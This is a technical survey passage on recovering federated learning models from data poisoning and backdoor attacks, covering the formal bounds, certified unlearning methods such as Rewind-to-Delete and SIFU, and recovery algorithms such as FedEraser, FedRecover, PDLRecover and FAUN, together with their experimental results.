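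### Counting the damage in extra iterations

Engineers who deal with failed machines often rely on later training to repair the damage. *Fault Tolerance in Iterative-Convergent Machine Learning* (Qiao, Aragam and colleagues, 2018) treats any unwanted change to the parameters as a perturbation, including changes caused by restoring an old checkpoint. It counts how many extra iterations training needs to make up for the perturbation.

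Their formula assumes that each iteration multiplies the distance to the solution x* by at most c, where c is less than 1. If iteration ℓ suffers a perturbation δ(ℓ), and there are no more perturbations after iteration T, then

extra iterations ≤ log(1 + P/‖x(0) − x*‖) / log(1/c)

P = Σ_{ℓ≤T} c^(−ℓ) · E‖δ(ℓ)‖

where E denotes an average over any randomness. The factor c^(−ℓ) gives more weight to late perturbations, because they undo more progress.

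Suppose a model starts 100 units from the solution and c = 0.99. After 500 iterations it is at most 0.66 units away. A perturbation of 0.66 units at that point adds at most 69 iterations, one of 10 units adds at most 277, and one of 100 units adds about 500, which is as many as the run has already done.

In Qiao and colleagues' tests with logistic regression, this bound was far above the actual number of extra iterations for random perturbations. It was close to the actual number when they pushed the model directly away from the solution, as an attacker would.

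SCAR is a recovery system, designed using the formula, for models whose parameters are spread over several machines. When some machines fail, SCAR reloads only the parameters those machines held. If a random fraction p of the parameters is lost, the expected squared size of the perturbation is p times that of a full rollback. SCAR can also save an eighth of the parameters eight times as often, choosing those that have changed most since they were last saved. When half the parameters were lost, the two techniques together reduced the extra iterations by 78 to 95 per cent across four types of model.

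SCAR's methods do not suit a poisoned run. Corrupted updates can affect every parameter, so reloading only some parameters leaves contamination in the rest. SCAR's checkpoint also combines parameters saved in different iterations, so in the hypothetical run it could contain some from before round 801 and some from after.

Qiao and colleagues warn that the formula can also fail for non-convex losses if a perturbation pushes the model into a different valley of the loss surface. If every iteration is perturbed by up to r, a permanent error of up to r · c/(1 − c) remains, which is 99r for c = 0.99. An undetected attacker who takes part in retraining can cause such repeated perturbations.

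### How far the bad rounds can move the model

To use the cost formula, the operator needs the distance between the contaminated checkpoint and the model a clean run would have reached. The bound below was derived for this purpose and is not a published theorem, although the proofs for SIFU and Rewind-to-Delete use similar steps.

Let v(t) be the model in a clean run, which follows the average honest gradient g. Let w(t) be the model in the attacked run, where the server's aggregate differs from g by at most Δ in each round. Both runs start from the last clean checkpoint. Subtracting one step from the other gives

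‖w(t+1) − v(t+1)‖ ≤ ‖w(t) − v(t)‖ + η‖g(w(t)) − g(v(t))‖ + ηΔ

The gradient changes at a rate of at most M, so the right-hand side is at most (1 + ηM)·‖w(t) − v(t)‖ + ηΔ. In other words, each round can enlarge the existing distance by a factor of 1 + ηM and add another ηΔ. Adding up s bad rounds gives

‖w − v‖ ≤ (Δ/M) · ((1 + ηM)^s − 1)

If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, the existing distance does not grow from round to round, so the total distance is at most ηΔs. If the loss is strongly convex, each round multiplies the existing distance by 1 − ημ, and the total never exceeds Δ/μ.

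The hypothetical run has 600 bad rounds before the alarm. For a general smooth loss, increasing the learning rate tenfold, from ηM = 0.001 to ηM = 0.01, then increases the bound nearly 500-fold, from about 0.82Δ/M to about 391Δ/M.

Honest retraining continues from this distance. The table gives the bounds in units of Δ/M for ηM = 0.01, assuming every remaining client is honest. The strongly convex loss has μ = M/10.

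| Honest loss | Checkpoint 900 | After 1,100 clean rounds | Checkpoint 1,400 | After 600 clean rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | 0.95 | 0.32 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Convex | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Any smooth loss | 1.7 | 97,000 | 391 | 153,000 |

The last row gives worst-case figures. Real training may stay much closer to the clean run, but smoothness alone does not guarantee it.

The operator also needs a value for Δ. Plain averaging puts no limit on Δ, but if robust aggregation satisfies its guarantee with B = 0, Δ is at most √κ times the spread G among honest gradients. For a trimmed mean with 20 attackers among 100 clients, that is about 1.6G.

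### Rewind-to-Delete

Rewind-to-Delete (Mu and Klabjan) uses a similar distance bound to certify unlearning, which is claim (3) from the first section. It is designed for an owner who holds all n training examples and wants to remove m of them.

1. The owner trains for T steps, computing every gradient over the whole dataset, and saves the model from step T − K.
2. Before using the final model, the owner adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every parameter.
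3. To remove m examples, the owner loads the saved model and takes K steps on the other n − m examples.
4. The owner adds fresh noise of the same size to the result.

An owner who did not save a checkpoint can work backwards from the final model before step 2 adds noise. Each earlier model solves w(t) = w(t+1) + η∇L(w(t)). If η is below 1/M, the owner can find the solution by minimising a convex function. A federated server cannot compute this gradient, but if it has stored all its aggregates, it can add them back one at a time.

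The theorem assumes that, for every possible example, the gradient changes at a rate of at most M and has length at most G. This G is unrelated to the measure of heterogeneity used above. The learning rate must be at most 1/M and at most n/(2(n − m)M), and ε must be at most 1. The method is then (ε, δ) certified unlearning if

σ = (2mG/(Mn)) · h(K) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

h(K) = ((1 + ηMn/(n − m))^(T−K) − 1) · (1 + ηM)^K

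The proof compares the recovered model with one trained from the beginning on only the retained examples. For the first T − K steps, the original run also used the m examples that the owner later removed. These change the average gradient by at most 2Gm/n, so the two runs diverge much as in the previous derivation, with Δ = 2Gm/n. The proof uses a slightly looser version of this bound, which gives the first factor of h(K).

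For the last K steps, both runs use the same examples, but any existing distance between the models can still grow by a factor of 1 + ηM per step. This gives the second factor. If the final distance is small compared with σ, adding noise makes it hard to tell which model produced a given result.

The function h(K) falls to zero as K approaches T, since redoing every step is the same as retraining from scratch. Redoing fewer steps saves computation but requires more noise.

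Mu and Klabjan also bound the average squared gradient along the whole path, including the steps before the checkpoint. The noisy final model contributes only one of about T terms to this average, so the bound only weakly constrains that model's own gradient.

### How much noise the certificate needs

Suppose an owner removes 2 per cent of the examples from a run of 1,000 steps and wants a certificate with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The formula gives the following noise for each parameter, in units of G/M.

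| Steps redone | Noise, ηM = 0.001 | Noise, ηM = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.32 | 4,900 |
| 500 | 0.21 | 4,500 |
| 900 | 0.05 | 2,600 |
| 990 | 0.005 | 390 |

Redoing 900 steps requires noise of about 0.05G/M with the lower learning rate and about 2,600G/M with the higher one. With the higher rate, redoing all but ten steps still requires 390G/M. The total length of the noise also grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so for a million parameters it is about 1,000 times the figure in the table.

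These values are large because of the factor (1 + ηM)^K, which allows for the two runs separating as they did in the example with two valleys. The proof has to cover this case even if the actual loss has no such valleys.

### Tests on hospital stays and faces

Mu and Klabjan tested the method on two datasets. eICU contains records of intensive-care patients, and they trained a neural network with 136,386 parameters on 94,449 records to predict whether a patient would stay in hospital for more than a week. Lacuna-100 contains 32,000 training photographs of 100 celebrities, and they trained a network with 11 million parameters to classify the celebrities as male or female. They then removed about 1 per cent of the eICU data and 2 per cent of Lacuna-100, deleting all the data for each patient or celebrity they chose.

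They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. They also ran membership inference attacks, in which an attacker tries to distinguish examples that the owner removed from examples that were never in the training data. The version in the table compares the model's outputs before and after unlearning, and a score near 0.5 means the attack fails.

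| Lacuna-100 model | AUC, removed people | AUC, test set | Attack score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.999 | 0.984 | – |
| Original, trained further on retained data | 0.998 | 0.985 | 0.850 |
| Rewound, 74% of steps redone, no noise | 0.938 | 0.986 | 0.813 |
| Rewound, 74% of steps redone, σ = 0.01 | 0.900 | 0.953 | 0.721 |
| Retrained from scratch | 0.946 | 0.984 | 0.810 |

Without noise, the rewound model performed much like the one retrained from scratch. Noise made the attack less successful but reduced AUC on the test set by about three percentage points. The attack scores are hard to interpret because the attack scored 0.81 even against the model retrained from scratch, which was never trained on the removed people's data. Mu and Klabjan suggest that such attacks respond partly to other differences between the two groups of examples.

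More rewinding did not always bring the model closer to the retrained one. Without noise, AUC on the removed people was 0.968 after redoing 7 per cent of the steps, 0.883 after 26 per cent and 0.957 after 56 per cent.

On eICU, removing the patients barely changed AUC on their records, which was 0.745 for the original model, 0.745 after retraining from scratch and 0.744 after rewinding 74 per cent with noise. Attack scores were close to 0.5 for every method, so this dataset is a weak test of unlearning.

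The time saved was roughly proportional to the number of steps skipped. Training on Lacuna-100 took 4.57 hours, and redoing 44 per cent of it took 2.06 hours. Training on eICU took 231 seconds, and redoing 49 per cent of it took 114 seconds.

The noise in these tests was far too small for a meaningful certificate. For eICU, Mu and Klabjan report estimates of 0.2065 for M and 0.5946 for G, with a learning rate of 0.01. The dataset and batch sizes imply about 3,600 training steps. With these values, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the formula requires noise of about 400 per parameter when the owner redoes 74 per cent of the steps, but the tests used noise of 0.01. Mu and Klabjan acknowledge that all the certified methods they tested gave useful accuracy only at very high values of ε, where it is only a relative measure of privacy.

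Even the figure of 400 may be too low. The paper estimates M by making small random changes to the trained model and measuring how the gradient changes, which can miss sharper changes elsewhere. It also prints the formula for this estimate upside down, dividing the change in parameters by the change in gradient. If the experiments used the printed formula, M was at least 4.8, and the required noise would be enormous. The tests also used batches of 2,048 or 512 examples, although the theorem requires every gradient to be computed on the whole dataset.

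### Random batches, and rewinding versus continuing

Mu and Klabjan (2025), in *Descend or Rewind?*, extend the guarantee to training on random batches. They imagine both runs choosing the same batches wherever possible, which limits the average distance between them. For T = 1,000, K = 900, ηM = 0.01 and 2 per cent of the data removed, the bound on this average is 528G/M for a general smooth loss and 0.04G/M for a convex one. For a strongly convex loss with μ = M/10, it is about 0.025G/M. (This last figure follows from the paper's lemma. The theorem as printed contains an extra factor of the learning rate, which would make the noise too small.)

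A bound on the average distance gives a much weaker certificate, because the actual distance may be far larger than the average. If the average is at most Σ, the chance that the distance exceeds Σ/δ is at most δ. The noise therefore has to cover a distance of Σ/δ, and the resulting guarantee is (ε, 2δ). With δ = 0.00001, this multiplies the noise by 100,000, so even the convex example needs noise of about 19,000G/M.

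The paper also compares rewinding with continuing from the final model on the retained data. For strongly convex losses, continuing can give the tighter guarantee because both runs converge to the same minimum. For neural networks, rewinding worked better. On eICU, rewinding moved the model towards the retrained one, while continuing moved it away from both the original and the retrained model. On Lacuna-100, continuing barely changed the model, apparently because the gradient was already close to zero. Rewinding changed it but did not bring it noticeably closer to the retrained model.

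*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) gives stronger evidence against continuing from the final model. Its auditor repeatedly trains a model on a random half of some candidate batches, applies the unlearning method, and guesses from the result which batches the model had seen. If it guesses well enough, no certificate with a small ε can be true. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour images in 100 classes, continued training on the retained images had an ε of at least about 80. Such a guarantee is worthless because it allows probabilities to differ by a factor of more than 10³⁴.

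A method with a certificate for convex losses did even worse on this non-convex network, with an ε of at least 142.5. The audit did not contradict the ε claimed for Rewind-to-Delete, but this is only weak support because the audit often misses real leaks. For another certified method, its lower limit on ε was about zero even when the claimed ε was 100,000. Sarmasarkar and colleagues also ran the test for δ = 0, whereas the certificate for Rewind-to-Delete has a positive δ.

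According to the survey *SoK* (2026), many other methods for certifying unlearning in neural networks require a smooth loss or a positive-definite Hessian, and modern networks may have neither. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) avoids both assumptions by limiting the norm of each gradient or of the model's weights and adding noise during retraining. Mu and Klabjan point out that its guarantee is weaker because it compares models that have unlearned different data with each other instead of with a retrained model.

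*Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) reduces the noise by using an estimate of the actual distance between the two starting models instead of a worst-case distance. The certificate holds only if the models are as close as estimated. After an attack, the operator would need to know how far the contaminated checkpoint is from a clean one, but has no clean one to compare it with.

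### Why private clients fall outside the theorem

Rewind-to-Delete assumes that the owner knows exactly which examples remain and can compute their gradients, but a federated server can do neither. The theorem covers only plain gradient descent on the full dataset with a constant learning rate. This excludes momentum, the widely used optimiser Adam, and the common federated setup in which randomly selected clients each take several local steps.

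An attacker who can send an update of any size can violate the assumption that every gradient has length at most G. The server can partly fix this by shortening every longer update to length G. If it then identifies and excludes all 20 attackers in the hypothetical run, the drift bound applies with Δ = 2G · 20/100 = 0.4G, whatever updates the attackers sent.

Returning to round 800 and redoing 1,200 rounds with ηM = 0.001 then requires noise of about 8G/M for ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. As with SIFU, the bound includes the attackers' first 800 rounds, even though the attackers behaved honestly in those rounds.

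Limiting the length of updates does not solve the problem of an attacker who remains, because the proof needs each remaining participant to report similar gradients for similar models. An attacker can send one update in the real recovery and could send the opposite update in the imagined comparison run, even if the two models were identical. The smoothness assumption does not limit how far apart this drives the runs.

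### The federated alternative, SIFU

SIFU, the federated method from the previous section, removes a client instead of a set of known examples. It returns to the latest checkpoint where that client's score is within a budget. The two methods differ mainly in when they add noise and how they limit the influence of what they remove.

| | Rewind-to-Delete | SIFU |
|---|---|---|
| What it removes | Examples the owner holds | A client whose data the server never sees |
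| Limit on their influence | Worst case, based on G | Measured from the client's actual updates |
| When it adds noise | After retraining | Before retraining |
| Growth per step for a smooth loss | 1 + ηM | 1 + ηM in the theorem, 1 in the tests |
| What it needs from the rest | Known data and full gradients | Honest gradient steps on private data |

SIFU's budget depends on the noise the operator is willing to add:

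budget = εσ / √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

For CIFAR-10, with ε = 10, δ = 0.01 and σ = 0.05, the server could return to the latest checkpoint with a score of at most 0.16. Lowering ε to 1 with the same noise would reduce that limit to 0.016, so the server would have to return to an earlier checkpoint.

Adding the noise before retraining lets honest clients restore the accuracy lost to it. The certificate remains valid because the removed client takes no part in the retraining. In a variant without the rollback, Fraboni and colleagues added enough noise to the final model to cover the client's whole contribution. On the harder image datasets, this noise was so large that the model could not recover.

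The proof covers training in which every client takes an exact gradient step in every round, but the tests used random batches and selected only 5 to 20 of the 100 clients per round.

SIFU also lets clients hide their individual updates from the server. Each client can calculate its own contribution to the score from its local model and the new shared model, and send only that number. This works for an honest client who later asks to leave, but a malicious client could report a contribution close to zero, and the server would accept a checkpoint that the client had heavily contaminated.

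## Rebuilding the model from stored updates

Even after a return to round 800, each honest client in the hypothetical run would have to compute and send 1,200 more updates. This drains phone batteries and uses bandwidth, and some clients may no longer be available. The server usually has storage and computing power to spare, and it has already received updates from the honest clients. Several recovery methods store those updates and use them in place of some or most of the clients' work.

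The stored history took up to 200 gigabytes in Cao and colleagues' experiments with FedRecover. They estimate that it would take about 100 terabytes for a million clients who each take part in 100 rounds of training a small image classifier. The server must also see each client's update, which ordinary secure aggregation prevents.

### Why the server cannot just replay old updates

The recovery method that needs the least computation would start from the initial model and apply the honest clients' stored updates in order, leaving out the attackers'. This fails because each stored update is the gradient of a client's loss at the model that client received, and the attackers had already changed that model.

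In the earlier example with seven participants, the five honest losses are lowest on average at θ = 3, but two attackers make training settle at θ = 4. At θ = 4, the honest updates average +1 in every round, which pushes θ down, and the attackers' updates cancel that push. If the server replays only the honest updates, that push is no longer cancelled. Starting from θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, the replayed θ rises to about 1.7, then falls to −6 after 100 rounds and −96 after 1,000.

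Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning*, measured the effect on MNIST with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. After an untargeted attack, replay gave a test error of 90 per cent, the same as guessing among ten digits, while retraining gave 5 to 7 per cent. After a backdoor attack, the replayed models had an attack success rate of zero but misclassified at least 85 per cent of ordinary images. A low attack success rate is therefore weak evidence of recovery unless accuracy on ordinary images is reported too.

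Replay seems to do less harm when the removed clients were honest. In tests described below, it left accuracy at around 75 per cent after honest clients dropped out. This fits the example, where the drift comes from a steady push that the attackers had been cancelling.

### FedEraser

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Federated Unlearning*, proposed FedEraser, which introduced the rescaling that Crab later used, with stored lengths and new directions:

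calibrated update = ‖stored update‖ · (new update / ‖new update‖)

FedEraser starts from the initial model. For each stored round, the remaining clients train briefly on the current recovered model, and the server rescales and averages their results. The expected speed-up is fourfold because the server stores updates from only every second round and clients do half their usual local training in each.

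Liu and colleagues tested FedEraser with 20 clients on four datasets, removing one ordinary client each time. Its accuracy differed from that of retraining by 0.61 percentage points on average, and it ran 3.4 to 4.8 times as fast. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 56.2 per cent, compared with 40.8 per cent for replay. In a model that predicts income from census data, the last layer's parameters differed in direction from the retrained ones by an average of about 4 degrees with FedEraser and 10.6 degrees with replay.

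Storing updates from fewer rounds saves more time but appears to leave more of the removed client's influence in the model. When Liu and colleagues stored updates every 10 rounds instead of every round on the census data, accuracy on the removed client's records rose from 83.8 to 84.4 per cent, while accuracy on the test set fell slightly.

These tests involved no attack, and the paper proves no bound on the distance to the retrained model. The stored lengths also come from the old run, which matters more if that run was poisoned. In the seven-participant example, the honest clients' updates near θ = 4 have lengths 3, 2, 1, 0 and 1. With those lengths and fresh directions, FedEraser settles close to θ = 2 instead of 3. It doesn't diverge as replay does, but it gives the most influence to the client whose own optimum is furthest from the poisoned model.

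### FedRecover's estimate

FedRecover also starts from the initial model, but in most rounds it asks the clients for nothing. The server estimates what each client would have sent. Let w̄(t) be the model in round t of the original, poisoned run and ḡᵢ(t) the update that client i sent then. Let ŵ(t) be the recovered model in the same round. The client's exact update would be

gᵢ(t) = ḡᵢ(t) + Hᵢ(t) · (ŵ(t) − w̄(t))

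where Hᵢ(t) is the client's Hessian (the matrix that describes how the gradient changes with each parameter), averaged along the straight line between the two models. In the seven-participant example the curvature is 1 everywhere, so a client that sent w̄ − c gets the corrected update (w̄ − c) + (ŵ − w̄) = ŵ − c. This is exactly what the client would have computed, and recovery follows the same path as retraining.

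Real networks have too many parameters for the server to compute this matrix, which would have a trillion entries for a model with a million parameters. FedRecover therefore uses L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm that estimates the product of the matrix and a vector without building the matrix. For each client, the server keeps the two most recent rounds in which the client computed an exact update. For each of these rounds, it calculates the difference between the recovered and original models, Δw, and the difference between the client's new and old updates, Δg. If the model had a single parameter, the estimated curvature would be Δg/Δw. With many parameters, L-BFGS matches the latest observed change and assumes an average curvature of ⟨Δg, Δw⟩/⟨Δw, Δw⟩ in directions unrelated to the stored differences.

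FedRecover estimates a separate matrix for each client. Cao and colleagues found that using one shared matrix for all clients, as FLDetector does, could leave the recovered model with accuracy close to random guessing.

The method grew out of work on deleting examples from a central dataset. *DeltaGrad* (Wu, Dobriban and Davidson, 2020) stores the average gradient from each training step, corrects it with L-BFGS and subtracts the gradients of the deleted examples. A federated server cannot compute those gradients because it does not have the data, so FedRecover corrects each remaining client's update separately.

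### When clients still compute exact updates

An estimate can go wrong when the curvature changes. Take the loss ¼(w² − 1)², whose gradient is w³ − w. Suppose that at the last exact update the original model was at 0.1 and the recovered one at 0.2, which gives an estimated curvature of −0.93. If the two models have since moved to 0.6 and 0.9, the server estimates a gradient of −0.66, but the true one is −0.17. The step goes in the right direction but is nearly four times too long. Such errors accumulate, so FedRecover asks for exact updates on four occasions:

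1. All clients compute exact updates in the first 20 rounds, which gives L-BFGS its first observations (warm-up).
2. After that, they do so in every tenth round (periodic correction).
3. A single client does so whenever any entry of its estimated update is abnormally large (abnormality fixing). The server sets the threshold so that at most one in a million entries in the remaining clients' original updates exceeded it in any round.
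4. All clients do so in the last five rounds (final tuning).

In a run of 2,000 rounds, the scheduled occasions total 20 + 197 + 5 = 222 rounds, a saving of 88.9 per cent. In one backdoor test, the savings for individual clients ranged from 88.5 to 88.9 per cent, so abnormality fixing required at most about eight more updates from each client.

Cao and colleagues removed these safeguards one at a time. The table gives the percentage of test inputs misclassified after recovery from an untargeted attack. Purchase is a dataset of shopping records.

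| Version | MNIST | Purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 7 | 13 |
| Without final tuning | 9 | 18 |
| Without abnormality fixing | 26 | 14 |
| Without periodic correction | 37 | 35 |

The server also needs the estimates. When it used only the scheduled exact rounds, the error on MNIST was 61 per cent.

### The theorem

Cao and colleagues bound the distance between the recovered model ŵ and the model w that comes from retraining from scratch, which is claim (2) from the first section. They assume the following:

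- Each client's loss is strongly convex with a curvature of at least μ, and its gradient changes at a rate of at most L.
- Every estimated update is within a distance M of the exact one. (This M is unrelated to the smoothness constant above, which is now L.)
- The server combines updates by plain weighted averaging and does not use abnormality fixing.
- The learning rate η is at most 1/L.
- The server has detected every malicious client.

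Then, with q = √(1 − ημ),

‖ŵ(t) − w(t)‖ ≤ q^t · ‖ŵ(0) − w(0)‖ + ηM · (1 − q^t)/(1 − q)

To see why, let Δ be the difference between the two models in some round, and u the difference between their average gradients. If the clients compute exact updates, the squared distance after the round is

‖Δ − ηu‖² = ‖Δ‖² − 2η⟨Δ, u⟩ + η²‖u‖²

Strong convexity gives ⟨Δ, u⟩ ≥ μ‖Δ‖², and smoothness together with convexity gives ⟨Δ, u⟩ ≥ ‖u‖²/L. Using each inequality for half of the middle term leaves at most

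(1 − ημ)‖Δ‖² − η(1/L − η)‖u‖²

The second part cannot raise the total when η ≤ 1/L, so an exact round multiplies the distance by at most q. An estimated round does the same and adds an error of at most ηM. Repeating this for t rounds gives the theorem. (The published proof works client by client and at one point uses a false inequality for the squared length of a weighted average. Working with the average gradient, as here, avoids this and gives the same result.)

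As t grows, the first term disappears and the bound approaches

ηM/(1 − √(1 − ημ))

For small steps, √(1 − ημ) is close to 1 − ημ/2, so this limit is roughly 2M/μ. The faster rate from the previous section, 1 − ημ per round, would halve the limit to M/μ. If the estimates were perfect, M would be zero and FedRecover would converge to the retrained model.

The limit is of little use for runs as short as those in the experiments. With the learning rate of 0.0003 used for MNIST and μ = 1, 2,000 rounds reduce an initial difference by only about a quarter. A simpler bound is more useful here. If both runs start from the same model, the errors can add up to at most ηMt, which is 0.6M after 2,000 rounds.

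### Why the theorem does not cover neural networks

Both bounds are useful only if M is small, and the theorem assumes a value for M without deriving one. If the true and estimated curvatures both lie between μ and L, M could be as large as (L − μ) times the distance between the recovered and poisoned models. With L/μ = 100, even the better limit, M/μ, would then be 99 times that distance. A more damaging attack tends to drive the two models further apart, which leaves L-BFGS with a larger correction to estimate.

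Wu and colleagues prove that, for strongly convex losses, deleting r of n examples leaves a final error that shrinks faster than r/n as r/n gets smaller. Their proof requires r/n to be small, every gradient to have limited length, and the Hessian to change smoothly. A federated attack can violate the first two requirements, since a fifth of the clients may be malicious and their updates can have any length.

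Neural networks are not strongly convex, so nothing guarantees that the recovered and retrained models stay close. For a general smooth loss, each round can multiply the distance between them by 1 + ηL, as in the bound on contamination in the previous section. With ηL = 0.01, the bound after 2,000 rounds is about 440 million times M/L. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this gap and rely on experiments for neural networks. The update formula itself also requires the gradient to change smoothly, which it does not do in networks with the common ReLU activation, including one they tested.

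Wu and colleagues faced the same difficulty. For a small neural network, they computed exact gradients throughout the first quarter of training, at every second step after that, and wherever the loss was not locally convex. Deletion was about 1.4 times as fast as retraining, compared with up to 6.5 times for logistic regression.

Wang and colleagues study a variant that checks each estimate against the client's stored updates. They prove the same bound as Cao and colleagues under the same main assumptions, which still include strong convexity.

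### FedRecover's experiments

Cao and colleagues tested FedRecover on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, Purchase and smartphone sensor readings labelled by human activity. The first three datasets each had 100 clients, and the last had 30, one per person who supplied data. By default, 20 per cent of clients were malicious. Training took 2,000 rounds for the image datasets and 1,000 for the others. The server combined client updates using plain averaging, the median or the trimmed mean. The attackers either reduced overall accuracy or planted a backdoor.

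FedRecover's error and attack success rates were similar to those of retraining across these tests. In the MNIST test from the first section, where 40 clients planted a backdoor, both methods cut the backdoor's success rate to 1 per cent and produced models with a test error of 7 per cent. FedRecover saved the clients 88 per cent of the work. Replaying the stored updates gave nearly random models.

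The saving shrinks when clients' data differ more. After an untargeted attack, these differences make more of the estimates look abnormal, so the server requests exact updates more often. When the data differed greatly, both FedRecover and retraining had fairly high error rates because the aggregation rules worked poorly.

Retraining can also save communication if clients process more data in each round. With 50 batches per client per round instead of one, retraining needed 35 per cent less communication than FedRecover but more than 30 times as much client computation.

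These figures include only the clients' work, not the server's. Jiang and colleagues measured 2.67 seconds per round for FedRecover on MNIST, compared with 1.47 for retraining, and saw frequent extreme values in FedRecover's loss during recovery. FedRecover may still finish sooner in a real federation, where the server has to wait for phones to reply, but these simulations do not show it.

### No clean checkpoint in the tests

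In Cao and colleagues' experiments, the attackers were active in every original round, so the only clean model was the initial one. The experiments therefore could not test rolling back to a clean checkpoint from the middle of a run.

FedRecover's formula could start from such a checkpoint. In the hypothetical run, the stored history ends when the alarm goes off after round 1,400, so clients must compute the last 600 rounds normally, wherever recovery starts. With FedRecover's default settings and no abnormal estimates, each honest client would compute the following number of updates.

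| Recovery | Updates per honest client |
|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | 2,000 |
| Retraining from round 800 | 1,200 |
| FedRecover from the initial model | 758 |
| FedRecover from round 800 | 678 |

Starting from the clean checkpoint instead of the initial model saves each client 800 updates with ordinary retraining but only 80 with FedRecover. The main benefit for FedRecover would be accuracy, since the server would estimate updates over 600 rounds instead of 1,400 and errors would have less time to build up. But if the operator mistakenly chose a contaminated checkpoint, even perfect estimates would only reproduce retraining from that checkpoint. Starting FedRecover from the initial model avoids this risk but requires 80 more updates per client.

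### PDLRecover: recovery without a server

FedRecover keeps a complete record of every client's updates on one server, and someone might reconstruct private data from it. *PDLRecover* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to networks without a server, in which clients exchange updates directly.

Each client hides its updates with Shamir's secret sharing. To share the number 5, a client might randomly choose the line 5 + 2x and give one peer the line's value at x = 1, which is 7, and another peer the value at x = 2, which is 9. Neither value reveals the secret, but the two together determine the line. If a second client shares the number 7 through the line 7 + 3x, the peers receive 10 and 13. Each peer adds its two values, giving 17 and 22, and the line through these sums has the value 12 at x = 0. The clients learn that the total is 12 without learning that it came from 5 and 7.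 Larger groups use polynomials of higher degree, so more peers would have to collude to uncover a secret.

In PDLRecover, clients store shares of one another's updates, run L-BFGS on the shares, and combine the results into one estimated update for the whole group. Li and colleagues argue that this works because reconstruction from shares is linear, as in the example. But L-BFGS is not linear, because it multiplies and divides gradient differences. Suppose the stored model difference is (1, 0) and two gradient differences are (1, 1) and (1, −1). For a step of (0, 1), standard L-BFGS gives results that sum to (0, 4), but applying it to the summed gradient difference (2, 0) gives (0, 2). The reconstructed estimate may therefore differ from the one FedRecover's method would give. PDLRecover restates FedRecover's theorem with the same assumptions, including a bounded estimation error, so it does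 not establish how large this difference is.

Li and colleagues tested the system with 200 clients, 10 to 60 of them malicious, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and the activity data. Accuracy after recovery was about 91 per cent on the image datasets and 92 per cent on the activity data, compared with about 93 and 94 per cent for retraining. Running time fell by about a third. The attack was a backdoor, but the results do not include the attack success rate. These experiments also included the test of replay after honest clients dropped out.

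The default schedule uses exact updates in only 81 of 1,000 rounds, so estimating and exchanging shares must take up much of the remaining time. Every client also needs enough storage for the history and a connection to every other client, so the method suits a group of hospitals better than a large number of phones.

### FAUN: subtracting the attack

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, start from the poisoned model instead of rebuilding from the beginning. Their method, FAUN, tries to push the model back in the direction opposite to the attack:

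1. The server averages each detected client's last 10 updates to estimate the direction in which that client was pushing.
2. Using a small clean dataset of its own, called a proxy dataset, it searches for a limited change to this average that makes the push as harmful as possible.
3. It averages the results over all detected clients and removes this combined push from the model in each of the first 10 recovery rounds, while the honest clients continue training.
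4. The honest clients then train for about 40 more rounds without this step.

The main test used MNIST with 20 clients, 6 of them malicious, and an original run of 200 rounds. FAUN took 50 rounds and the other methods took 200.

| Method | Accuracy after untargeted attack | Accuracy after backdoor | Attack success rate | Time after untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAUN | 96.3% | 97.3% | 0.5% | 124 s |
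| FedRecover | 92.7% | 90.4% | 0.5% | 790 s |
| FedEraser | 95.3% | 91.8% | 1.1% | 490 s |
| Crab | 93.6% | 93.7% | 0.8% | 376 s |
| Retraining | 97.8% | 97.8% | 0.3% | 406 s |

FedRecover and FedEraser both took longer than retraining in this simulation. On CIFAR-10, FAUN raised accuracy from 31.3 to 82.2 per cent after an untargeted attack, compared with 84.5 per cent for retraining. On a text classifier, it reduced the attack success rate from 44.2 to 2.7 per cent.

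The printed equations have a sign error. Training subtracts each update from the model, so undoing a malicious update means adding it back, but the recovery equation subtracts it again. In the two-parameter model under the attack on Krum, b is 9 after 100 malicious rounds, and every attacker's average update for b is −0.9. Ten recovery rounds would raise b to 18 with the printed sign, but lower it to 0 with the correct one. The good results suggest the experiments used the correct sign.

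The exact cancellation in this example is a coincidence, because FAUN does not account for how long the attack lasted. After 600 malicious rounds b would be 54, and the same ten steps would leave it at 45, so the trigger z = 1,000 would still move the prediction by 45,000. The proxy dataset wouldn't help, because z is zero in all its clean examples and nothing in them would lead the search for a more harmful push to change b. Honest training does not reduce b either.

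In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, two of these subtraction rounds brought the attack success rate below 10 per cent, and eight or more brought it below 1 per cent. But FAUN gives no bound on how far the recovered model is from a retrained one, so an operator without the trigger cannot directly tell whether the backdoor is gone.

FAUN needs much less storage than FedRecover, although the server must keep the last 10 updates from every client because the malicious clients have not yet been identified. The proxy dataset may be harder to obtain, since federated learning is often chosen because the server has no suitable data. A server with clean data could also train the poisoned model on it directly. Cao and colleagues found that this needed about 1,000 clean MNIST images to match FedRecover and worked much less well when the mix of digits differed from the clients' data.

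## When malicious clients take part in the recovery

The proofs for the federated recovery methods assume that every remaining client is honest. FedRecover's theorem requires the server to have detected every malicious client, and SIFU's requires the remaining clients to take ordinary gradient steps on their own data. Experiments often make the same assumption. *Not All Retained Clients Are Equal* (2026), which studies how to choose the clients for a recovery, simulates 64 clients, one of them malicious, and removes that one, leaving only honest clients.

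In the hypothetical run, a detector might find only 12 of the 20 attackers and flag 5 honest clients. That would leave 83 clients in the recovery, 8 of them malicious.

### Why the server cannot check

The server cannot recompute a client's update because it lacks the data. Consistency tests do not help either, because an attacker who follows the training protocol on made-up data passes them.

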